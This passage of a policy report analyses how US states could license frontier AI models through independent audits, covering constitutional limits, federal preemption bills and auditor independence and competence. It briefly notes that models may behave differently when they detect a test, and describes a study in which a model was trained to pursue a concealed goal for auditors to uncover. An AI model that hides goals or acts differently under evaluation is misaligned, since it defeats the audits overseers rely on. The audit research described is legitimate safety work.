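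The last alternative is for government to do the testing itself. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), starts from the industry's complaint that no private market for independent audits exists yet. ARI concludes that government must examine developers first and can later hand work to approved private firms, while keeping the power to act if those firms fail. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that private assessors are most useful when there are too many products for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government examiners would also avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a developer pays its own auditor, and federal ones could use classified information about weapons.

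Government testing would replace the private auditor and could work without a licence, as in OpenAI's blueprint. A state could also make such testing a licence condition if it could hire the people to run it.

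## What a US state has the legal power to license

A state can license a business without permission from Congress. States license doctors, hospitals and electricians under their general power to protect health and safety, which lawyers call the police power. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that barred people from practicing medicine until a state board had approved their qualifications. Courts still uphold most licensing laws of this kind if the legislature had a plausible reason for them.

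An audit-based AI licence is harder to defend because developers sell their models nationwide, the models write text, and a private auditor's finding might close a business. Congress could also pass a law overriding the licence. No court appears to have ruled on an audit requirement for frontier AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about other industries, such as cotton, pork and film.

### Business that crosses state lines

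The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, explains that courts infer from this power a limit on state laws that applies even when Congress has passed no law on a subject. Under this limit, called the dormant commerce clause, a state may not favor local businesses over outside ones or burden interstate trade too heavily.

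The limit has sometimes barred a state from requiring a licence at all. The Allenberg Cotton Company, a merchant in Memphis, Tennessee, agreed to buy a Mississippi farmer's crop, and sued when the farmer did not deliver. Mississippi's highest court threw out the suit because Allenberg had never obtained the certificate that the state required of outside companies doing business there. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Allenberg Cotton Co. v. Pittman* (1974), because the company had no office, warehouse or regular staff in Mississippi and the cotton was bound for buyers in other states.

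A state therefore could not require a general business permit from a developer that only sells access over the internet from outside the state. But Mississippi's certificate did not make cotton safer, whereas in *California v. Thompson* (1941) the Supreme Court let California license agents who arranged car trips to other states, because the licence protected travelers from fraud and unfit operators.

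The state's reason for refusing a licence also matters. Washington refused to let a man run a bus line between Seattle and Portland because the route already had enough service. In *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925), the Supreme Court ruled against the state because the refusal aimed to prevent competition, not to protect safety. A state could refuse Larkfield a licence because its filters fail, but not because the market has enough chatbots. The Cato Institute (2026) wants to build a broader doctrine on *Buck*, under which judges would first ask whether a state law obstructs the national market, and then how heavily it burdens trade.

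The closest precedent for a condition on sales is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of certain pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in stalls too small to turn around in. The ban applied to farms both inside and outside California. Pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. *The New Landscape of State Extraterritoriality*, a law review article, notes that the justices unanimously rejected a broad rule against state laws with such effects.

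The producers also relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They lost this argument by five votes to four. Some of the five thought that judges could not weigh the welfare of pigs against money, and others saw no substantial burden on interstate trade. Six justices wanted to keep the balancing test.

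That test is the most likely ground for a commerce clause challenge to an AI licence. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*, none of the significant state AI laws treats local and outside businesses differently, so a challenger would have to prove an undue burden. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) thinks judges have shown little interest in such claims since *Ross* and expects Congress and the executive branch to settle these disputes instead. But a court might be less willing to uphold a licence requirement if a shortage of auditors delayed a model for 17 weeks, as in the earlier example. Accepting other states' audits would help the state defend its licence.

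Lawfare objects that *Ross* fits AI badly. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger stalls for California and raise the rest as before, but a developer cannot divide a training run by state. This is a strong argument against one state's rules on training but a weaker one against a condition on sales, because Larkfield could use stricter filters in that state or not sell there. *Ross* also left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* finds limits on such laws in other parts of the Constitution.

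A state has the strongest legal authority when it regulates how a model is used within its borders, such as when a Chicago hospital uses one to read scans. It can probably also put safety conditions on sales to its residents, if the same conditions apply to local developers. It can regulate training in a data center within the state, but would struggle to license training in another state.

### Whether releasing a model is speech

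The First Amendment limits a state's power to stop people from publishing or to force them to speak. The R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* argues that AI involves speech far more than earlier technologies did, so some state rules may be unconstitutional.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was protected speech and that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never reheard it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court agreed that code can be speech, but upheld an order barring a website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

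Model weights seem further from speech than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading billions of numbers. A model's answers have a better claim to protection as speech, since the public has a right to receive information as well as to publish it. The law on this is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage of the case.

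If a court treated a model as speech, requiring a licence to release it could be a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before anyone hears it. Courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, requires a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the film is unprotected. *Freedman* would move the burden of proof from the developer back to the state.

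The Supreme Court was more lenient toward permits for large gatherings in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) because they did not depend on what anyone planned to say. The city needed only clear criteria for its decisions and a way for applicants to challenge them in court. To get this treatment, a state would have to base licence refusals on what a system does, such as breaking into servers, or on how easily its weights could be stolen. New York's A. 3356, which would let an official judge an applicant's "character and general fitness", would be hard to defend under either case.

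Weapons tests are harder to classify. Larkfield's model is dangerous because of the information in its answers, so refusing a licence on that ground depends partly on content. The state would have to argue that it was stopping practical help with mass killing and restricting as little other speech as possible. It would have a good chance of succeeding if it required filters aimed at a few weapons, but a much smaller chance if it banned the whole model.

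Requiring reports raises a different problem, because the state is making a company speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells. Requiring a business to give opinions is legally riskier. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California sided with the social media company X against a California law that made platforms report how they define hate speech and misinformation. The same year, the court upheld a block on another California law, which made online businesses write reports on how their products might harm children, even though those reports would have been confidential.

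A developer could say the same about a duty to give its own view of catastrophic risk. A state would be safer asking the developer for facts, such as which tests it ran and the scores, and leaving the opinion to the auditor. Even then, the developer might object to having to publish the auditor's opinion on its own website. The AI company xAI made a related argument when it sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data.

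### When an auditor's finding can close a business

A state may not take property without due process of law, and a licence a company already holds usually counts as property. A company asking for its first licence has a weaker claim, but the state still needs a reason connected with the work to refuse it. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by considering what the company could lose, how likely a mistake is, and how much extra safeguards would burden the government. A frontier developer could lose hundreds of millions of dollars, and audit methods are immature, so a court would probably expect a full hearing before a long suspension.

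In an emergency, officials can act before holding a hearing if they hold one soon afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors halt coal mining immediately when they found an imminent danger.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contains a detailed version of this procedure for AI, most of which a state could copy. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on fresh findings, and the developer could challenge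 it in federal court.

Letting a private auditor make the decision adds another risk. Seattle once allowed a home for elderly poor people only if enough neighbors consented. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down that rule because the neighbors could refuse for selfish or arbitrary reasons and no official could overrule them. But in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court allowed a private company to calculate charges for a federal telephone fund because a public commission oversaw the company and kept the final say.

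The safest design therefore has the auditor apply published criteria, lets the developer answer the findings, and leaves the decision to an official. State constitutions may require more. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court applied an eight-part test and struck down powers that the legislature had given a private foundation to fight the boll weevil, a cotton pest. The auditor's other clients could also create a conflict of interest. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), a board of self-employed optometrists could not fairly judge optometrists who worked for a chain, because the board's members stood to gain the chain's customers. An auditor that also worked for Larkfield's rival might face the same objection.

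### What Executive Order 14365 can do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, attach conditions to federal funding, and propose a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state law. Taft's *Executive Order 14365*, a law firm note, explains that the order does not itself overturn any state law.

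The president cannot displace state law by order alone. Displacing it takes an act of Congress, a treaty with the force of law, a valid federal regulation or the Constitution. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not make Texas courts follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. When the Justice Department sues a state over an AI law, it still has to convince a judge that the state broke an existing rule.

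The threat to funding may work faster, because legislators who need federal broadband money might drop a bill that a court would have upheld. But an agency can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized to the money, and under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) those conditions must be clear and related to the money's purpose.

So far, the administration is not known to have targeted audit laws. In August 2026 the Justice Department backed xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). At the time of that report, a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban. A federal proposal in July named a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A ruling on either subject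 would have little bearing on safety audits. The task force that the Justice Department announced in November has a different purpose, which is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

The administration has also asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes a White House framework that calls such development "an inherently interstate phenomenon." States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, and control over their own use of AI.

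### What Congress could take away

Congress could pass a law ending a state's AI licence, even if the licence met every constitutional test. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft under which a federal center would license auditors. The draft would also have barred state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but only for three years.

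The draft would have stopped a state from licensing training, but its effect on a licence to sell was less clear. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), states could still have regulated activities on or after a model's deployment, including "distribution, offering, or use", and a condition on sales might have counted as one of these. Yet DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace several laws that impose duties on developers, including the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. LawAI, a legal research institute, considered the draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

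The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower in subject but much worse for an audit-based licence. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reports. Its definition of outside audits expressly includes any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of developing, training, evaluating or releasing a model. The ban would have no expiry date.

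In return, large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed organization to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards were adequate. State attorneys general could choose to receive reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. No developer would need approval before a release.

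States could still pass general laws that do not target AI developers, protect minors, set rules for companies that use AI, and decide what their own agencies buy. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether duties already in force, such as the audit in Illinois, would be barred. A state law that banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, without requiring an audit or report, would not clearly fall under any of the three barred subjects, though developers would surely argue that it conflicted with the federal scheme.

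Neither proposal is law. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, 2026, including one with audit requirements for developers of advanced AI, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

Two Democrats and a Republican outlined a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. It would set federal safety rules as "a floor – not a ceiling", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). If Congress passed it in that form, states could keep or add a licence. The sponsors had published only an outline and were still seeking advice on the text.

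### A developer in three states

Suppose Larkfield has its headquarters in California, trains its newest model in a Texas data center, and sells access to a hospital in Illinois, where it has no office or staff. The table shows what current law lets each state make conditional on an audit, and how the FRONTIER Act would change this.

| State | What it could condition on an audit | Weakest point | Under the FRONTIER Act |
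|---|---|---|---|
| California | Testing, internal use and storage of weights in its offices; sales to Californians | Any attempt to control the training in Texas | Barred |
| Texas | Training, and storage of weights, in the data center | Giving a private auditor the final decision | Barred |
| Illinois | The sale to the hospital; the hospital's use of the model | The burden of delay on interstate trade | Condition on Larkfield barred; condition on the hospital probably allowed |

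California might also claim power over the training, because Larkfield's engineers start and steer the run from San Francisco. Larkfield would reply that the computers are in Texas and that California cannot forbid what Texas allows. Nobody can be confident which side would win. California would do better to require an audit before Larkfield's staff use the finished model in their offices, because that use plainly happens in California.

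Texas has the clearest power over the training run. It could require an audit of the data center's security and of Larkfield's plans before the run begins. It could not apply the rule only to California companies or require a Texas auditor, because that would favor local business.

Under *Allenberg*, Illinois could not make Larkfield obtain a general business certificate for selling online. It could probably require an audit of any model sold to Illinois hospitals, wherever the developer trained it. The auditor could ask for records from Texas if they were relevant to the product's safety, just as California could ask how a farmer in Iowa kept pigs. If Larkfield refused, Illinois could block the sale but not stop the training.

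Illinois also licenses the hospital. It could bar hospitals from using unaudited models for work such as reading scans, and the audit duty would then fall on a business inside the state. Under the FRONTIER Act, this rule would probably count as regulation of a company that uses AI, as long as it placed no duties on Larkfield. But a hospital that built or owned its own version of the model might count as a developer, and the ban on state audit rules could then apply to it too. A condition on hospitals is the hardest of these rules to challenge, but it would protect only patients.

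## Independence: who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

Even a state with full legal power to require an audit may get a poor one if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Most outside work on frontier models now follows this pattern. Johnson describes evaluators as professionals who audit AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected.

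Independence involves several separate things, and an auditor can have some without the others:

- **Ties:** the auditor owns no part of the company and has no other business with it.
- **Control:** the company does not choose the auditor, set its pay, limit its work or dismiss it.
- **Publication:** the auditor can publish its findings, including those the company dislikes.
- **Staff:** people have to wait before moving between auditing a company and working for it.

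Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, hires a fictional audit firm called Brightwater. Brightwater owns no Larkfield shares and sells Larkfield nothing besides the audit, so it counts as a third party, but it meets none of the other conditions on the list. Larkfield chose it from five bidders, and Larkfield's fee makes up 40% of Brightwater's income. The contract excludes the data centers from the audit and lets Larkfield delete passages from the report. Brightwater's lead auditor has also applied for a job at Larkfield.

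Real arrangements can share some of these weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues write that developers usually share non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would fix part of this, but the developer would still pick the evaluator. As the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the framework, an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the developer and could publish nearly anything, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review, except confidential information.

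Letting a company choose its auditor can make the audit unreliable even if every auditor is honest. Suppose Larkfield's safeguards are doubtful, and each of five competent auditors has a 30% chance of judging them adequate. If the state assigns one auditor at random, Larkfield has a 30% chance of passing. If Larkfield can sound out all five and hire the most favorable, it passes whenever at least one would approve. Assuming the five reach their views separately, that chance is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

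Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors in either direction. A state could go further and make developers name every auditor they approached.

### A trial with polluting factories

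The best evidence on how much these rules matter comes from industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and sent the readings to the regulator.

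The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a price the two agreed | A central fund, at a flat rate that covered the cost of proper measurements |
| Who checked the readings | Almost nobody | Separate technical teams, which measured again at randomly chosen plants |
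| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for accurate auditors, in the second year |

The researchers also sent teams to remeasure pollution at plants under the old system, and found that auditors had greatly underreported it. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful part of smoke, but the true figure was about 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading helps the client most and attracts the least attention.

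Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The plants reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

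The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. A state that copied only the central payment might benefit much less than Gujarat did.

### What carries over to AI

An AI auditor who needs the client's business next year has a reason to please the client, just as a chimney auditor does. The re-checks are harder to apply to AI. A second team could put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the two readings. If Brightwater concludes that Larkfield's model poses a low risk of helping a terrorist, a second team can offer another opinion, but no instrument can determine which is right.

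Parts of an AI audit can be re-checked, as the chimney can. A second team can check whether Larkfield ran a promised test before release, run it again on the same version of the model, or look at who had access to the weights. If 30 of the 50 findings in a report are of this kind, the state could re-check five of them at random and base part of the auditors' pay on their accuracy. Auditors might then concentrate on the 30 findings that could affect their pay and neglect the 20 that required judgment. Unlike a chimney, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test.

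A state could test its auditors against a known right answer by occasionally mixing models with planted faults into their real work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and it failed. Such tests would measure auditors' skill better than their independence, though, because an auditor has no client to please in an exercise.

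The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder to spot suspicious results and to rotate auditors. The researchers had readings from hundreds of plants, so they could see a suspicious cluster just below the limit. Five audit reports a year would be too few to reveal such a pattern. If only three firms are qualified to audit Larkfield, random assignment gives it a one-in-three chance each year of getting the same firm again.

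Plants in Gujarat had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator could close them. An honest report about Larkfield would have less effect in a state that could only seek a $1 million fine.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial auditors have worked for decades under the arrangement that Gujarat's trial replaced, and their best-known failure is the audit of Enron. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company for 16 years, until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work. It also advised Enron on how to account for partnerships that helped the company hide losses and debts, and then audited those accounts.

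A special committee of Enron's board, led by William Powers, concluded in February 2002 that Andersen, the company's outside auditor, had not fulfilled its professional responsibilities. That July a US Senate subcommittee found that the board had failed to ensure Andersen's independence, because it let the firm also do consulting and internal audit work for Enron.

Enron got rid of a critic at Andersen without dismissing the firm. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist there, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

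Defenders of client payment argue that an auditor's reputation is worth more than any one fee. Enron brought in less than 1% of the worldwide revenue of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, so by this argument its investors should have been protected. But the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did. Andersen's collapse in 2002 may have made other accountants more careful. An AI audit firm with only a few possible clients would be under much greater pressure to please them, because losing one could cost it a third of its income.

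Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and required a committee of outside directors, rather than managers, to hire the auditor. If a member of the audit team takes a top finance job at the client, the audit firm must wait a year before auditing that client again. The audited company still pays for the audit. The Illinois AI law is looser because it does not expressly stop an auditor from advising the developer it audits.

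### Four ways to hire and pay

Illinois lets the developer hire and pay its auditor and relies on conflict-of-interest rules, which bar financial interests and any fee that depends on the result. These rules address the most obvious kind of pressure but not the auditor's interest in having its contract renewed. Suppose an auditor, Brightwater, makes a profit of $300,000 a year from a developer, Larkfield, and hopes to keep the work for five more years. Its fee this year is the same whether Larkfield passes or fails, but a harsh report might cost it $1.5 million in later profits.

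California's SB 813 adds a requirement that the developer pay the auditor a market rate that does not depend on the result. This stops a developer from hiding a gift in an inflated fee or paying too little for proper tests. But a market rate is hard to identify when there are only a few buyers and every contract is different. The developer can also still hire a different auditor the next year. If a serious conflict of interest comes to light, the auditor could lose its registration.

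With a common fee pool, developers don't pay their auditors directly. The *Safe and Secure Artificial Intelligence Plan*, a Kentucky campaign platform from Williams for KY, would fund safety reviews this way. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would likewise make one body responsible for both funding and independence. If five developers had combined revenue of $75 billion, a 0.01% levy would raise $7.5 million a year, enough for five audits at about $1 million each, with $2.5 million left for re-checks.

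A pool works only if developers do not choose the auditors it pays. If Larkfield could pick any approved auditor and send the bill to the pool, Brightwater would still have to please Larkfield to get the work. The Gujarat system combined central payment with random assignment for this reason. A pool also needs somebody to set the fees and defend its budget, since legislators might take money from it when the state budget is tight.

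The fourth model is the one in California's AB 1, under which the state would assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers.

| Model | Who chooses | Who pays | Main remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Losing next year's contract |
| California SB 813 | Developer | Developer, at a market rate | Losing next year's contract |
| Fee pool with random assignment | The body that runs the pool | All developers, through a levy | Pleasing the body that runs the pool |
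| California AB 1 (proposed) | State | Not stated in the sponsor's summary | Closeness to the developer, and pressure from the state |

Putting the government in charge replaces pressure from the audited company with pressure from politicians. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a federal AI safety center, is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A governor could similarly pressure a state's evaluators to spare a local employer or to punish a company that had funded an opponent.

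Fixed terms and published reports would help, and so would a rule that officials may dismiss an evaluator only for a stated cause. An outside body could also check the system. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the federal FRONTIER Act, the bill would order the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

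Randomly assigning auditors from a pool looks like the best starting point for a licence. The developer cannot reward a lenient auditor with more work, and the arrangement has been tested in a field trial, although in another industry. The main practical difficulty is the shortage of qualified firms, because random assignment gives little protection when the pool has only two.

### The evaluators in AB 1

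Even with pools and conflict rules, a visiting auditor sees little of what happens between visits, and AB 1 addresses this weakness. An evaluator who works at Larkfield every day might hear about the filter exemptions in the earlier example, which an auditor who comes once a year could easily miss.

Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices, but it invited them and can ask them to leave. Under AB 1, a large developer would have to accept evaluators assigned by the state.

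The summary by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan does not state who would pay the evaluators, how long they would stay, or what they could publish. State officials would issue emergency orders, so an evaluator who found a dangerous model would depend on them to act. The law would need to guarantee that evaluators could report to those officials without going through the developer.

Even if the state assigned the evaluator, a developer could still quietly obstruct the evaluator's work. Larkfield could answer requests in three weeks instead of three days, hold the real discussion before the official meeting, or hand over 40,000 documents without an index. The state could set deadlines for access and let the evaluator report delays without having to prove bad intent.

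Even if developers did not choose their evaluators, a developer that paid them directly could still influence them by offering bonuses, perks or future work. If the state paid them ordinary government salaries, it would struggle to hire people whom developers could pay several times as much. A levy on developers could fund higher salaries without giving any developer control over them.

### Coming to share the company's view

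An evaluator who joins Larkfield with no ties to it will develop some over time. After a year, most of what the evaluator knows about the company will have come from its staff, over lunch as well as in meetings. Suppose Larkfield has promised to run a minor test before each release but skips it 12 times, for reasons that sound sensible, and nothing bad happens. When the company skips the test a thirteenth time, the evaluator may no longer think it is worth reporting, while an outsider reading the records for the first time would see 13 broken promises.

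Bank supervision offers a close parallel. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had not acted on the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Some of the supervisors worked inside the large banks they supervised. The banks did not hire the supervisors, but Beim found that they deferred to the banks too much. One employee told Beim they saw this capture set in within three weeks on the job.

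The Federal Aviation Administration went further and let Boeing's own employees do much of its checking. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that these employees had inherent conflicts of interest, and that some had failed to pass important information to the agency. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, about four in ten respondents reported undue pressure. AB 1's evaluators would be in a better position because they would get their posts from the state.

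Rotating the evaluators is the obvious remedy, but it wastes what they have learned about the company. If an evaluator needs six months to learn Larkfield's systems and leaves after 18, they spend a third of the posting learning. A three-year posting reduces that to a sixth but gives friendships twice as long to form. The state could stagger the terms so that a newcomer always works beside somebody who knows the company. It could also ask a second team that never works in Larkfield's offices to read a sample of the evaluators' notes and decisions each year, and that team would be well placed to notice the 13 missing tests.

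Despite these risks, the case for embedding evaluators is strong. An evaluator who is slightly too sympathetic but sees the decision records may protect the public better than a detached auditor who sees only what the company sends. Embedding becomes dangerous if officials rely on the embedded evaluator and stop sending anyone else.

### A donor, a former employee and free computing

Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that doubts about independence have grown as developers have used outside evaluators more. Some concern relationships that an ordinary ban on financial interests would not cover.

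A nonprofit evaluator that accepts no money from Larkfield could still get 60% of its budget from a single donor who owns $200 million of Larkfield's shares. Because the evaluator itself has no stake in Larkfield, it could pass a conflict rule that looks only at the auditor's own interests. But it would know that a damning report might cost its main donor a lot of money. A donor with shares in a rival would create the opposite bias. Such overlaps occur in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, is also a major donor to nonprofits in the field.

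Donors can also raise doubts about an evaluator's beliefs. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported attacks on some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety. Believing that AI is dangerous is not a financial conflict, and a state that excluded everyone who believed it would lose many of the people who know how to test for the danger. A donor's shares in an AI company are a better ground for exclusion. The state could make evaluators disclose their large donors, and bar an evaluator from auditing a company if more than a tenth of the evaluator's budget comes from a donor with a significant stake in that company or a direct rival.

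A former employee is harder to judge. Someone who left Larkfield's safety team last year knows which records to ask for and which managers cut corners, but may still own Larkfield shares and may have designed the test being audited. A reasonable rule would require former employees to sell their shares, wait a year or two before auditing the company, and never review their own work. A permanent ban would be too strict because so few people are qualified.

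If Larkfield pays three times an auditor's salary, an auditor who hopes to work there has a reason to be agreeable throughout the audit. A critic of waiting periods might reply that this auditor has not yet gained anything, but the hope of a job is enough to create the incentive. A waiting period before auditors can join the company therefore matters more than one before former employees can audit it. It also makes auditing a less attractive career, and the state may have to pay auditors for some of the time they wait.

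Free computing is the most ordinary of these cases. Testing a frontier model thoroughly means sending it a huge number of requests, which might cost an auditor $400,000 at the normal price, so developers often give evaluators credits instead. METR, for example, has declined payment from developers for its evaluations but has accepted free access and computing credits. Credits are a much weaker inducement than a fee because the auditor uses them up in testing and makes no profit from them. But Larkfield could supply fewer credits next time, or stop supplying them just as the tests began to produce important results. It might also read the auditor's secret questions in its usage logs.

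The law could treat this computing, like documents, as part of the access a developer must provide. Larkfield would have to supply the amount the state set to any auditor the state assigned, and could look at the auditor's questions only to investigate a security problem. An auditor who needed more computing could ask the state for it and would owe Larkfield nothing.

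## Accreditation: who decides that an auditor is competent

An auditor with no ties to Larkfield can still be bad at the job. Suppose the state picks Brightwater at random and pays it from a common pool, but nobody at Brightwater knows that refusals can hide what a model can do. The firm would accept Larkfield's misleading score of 140 on biological weapons and honestly report that the model is safe to release. If the licence depended on that report, officials would approve a dangerous model.

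Under the Illinois law, the developer decides whether an auditor is competent, and the Attorney General can only object afterwards.

### Registered, licensed, designated or accredited

A hospital thinking of buying Larkfield's model might find any of these four words on Brightwater's report.

| Word | Who grants it | What they check | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | A state agency | That the forms and the fee have arrived | Who the auditor is and where to complain |
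| Licensed | A state agency or board | Whatever the law asks for, such as an exam | The auditor may lawfully do this work |
| Designated | A state agency | Whether the auditor meets criteria for a particular role | An official thought the auditor suited to that role |
| Accredited | A body that specializes in checking auditors and laboratories | Staff, methods and records, usually including a visit to watch the work | The auditor is competent and impartial in a stated kind of work |

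Unlike a licence, accreditation always includes a finding that the auditor is skilled. A state could license AI auditors after a difficult exam or after only a check for criminal convictions, and a hospital would have to read the law to find out which. A state could also combine the two by licensing only accredited auditors.

Even specialists confuse these terms. California's AB 1405 creates a registry and SB 813 creates a system of designation, but the Transparency Coalition's October 2026 article *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes them as creating a state licensing process for independent verification organizations (IVOs).

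### California's registry

Newsom signed both bills on September 9 (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The final text of the first bill gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2029 to open an online registry (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Earlier drafts called registration "enrollment" and set the deadline two years earlier. From 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering.

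An audit is covered if it assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A check of whether Larkfield follows the safety framework it must publish under SB 53 would probably count. An outside test of how well its model can hack probably would not, unless the tester was checking compliance.

To register, Brightwater would give its name and contact details, the California laws it audits under, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services in no more than 500 words. It would also submit its standard operating procedure, in which it must cite the standards it uses and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency would publish this information beside a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor. The act does not require the agency to test auditors' skill, although the agency may later adopt professional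 standards that cover competence.

Registered auditors may not audit their own work, and their staff may not look for a job with the client during the audit. The people assigned to an audit must together have the skills it needs, but the auditor is the first to judge whether they do. The auditor must list in its report anything within the audit's scope that it did not assess and any serious gaps in its access, and a hospital would learn more from that list than from the registration number.

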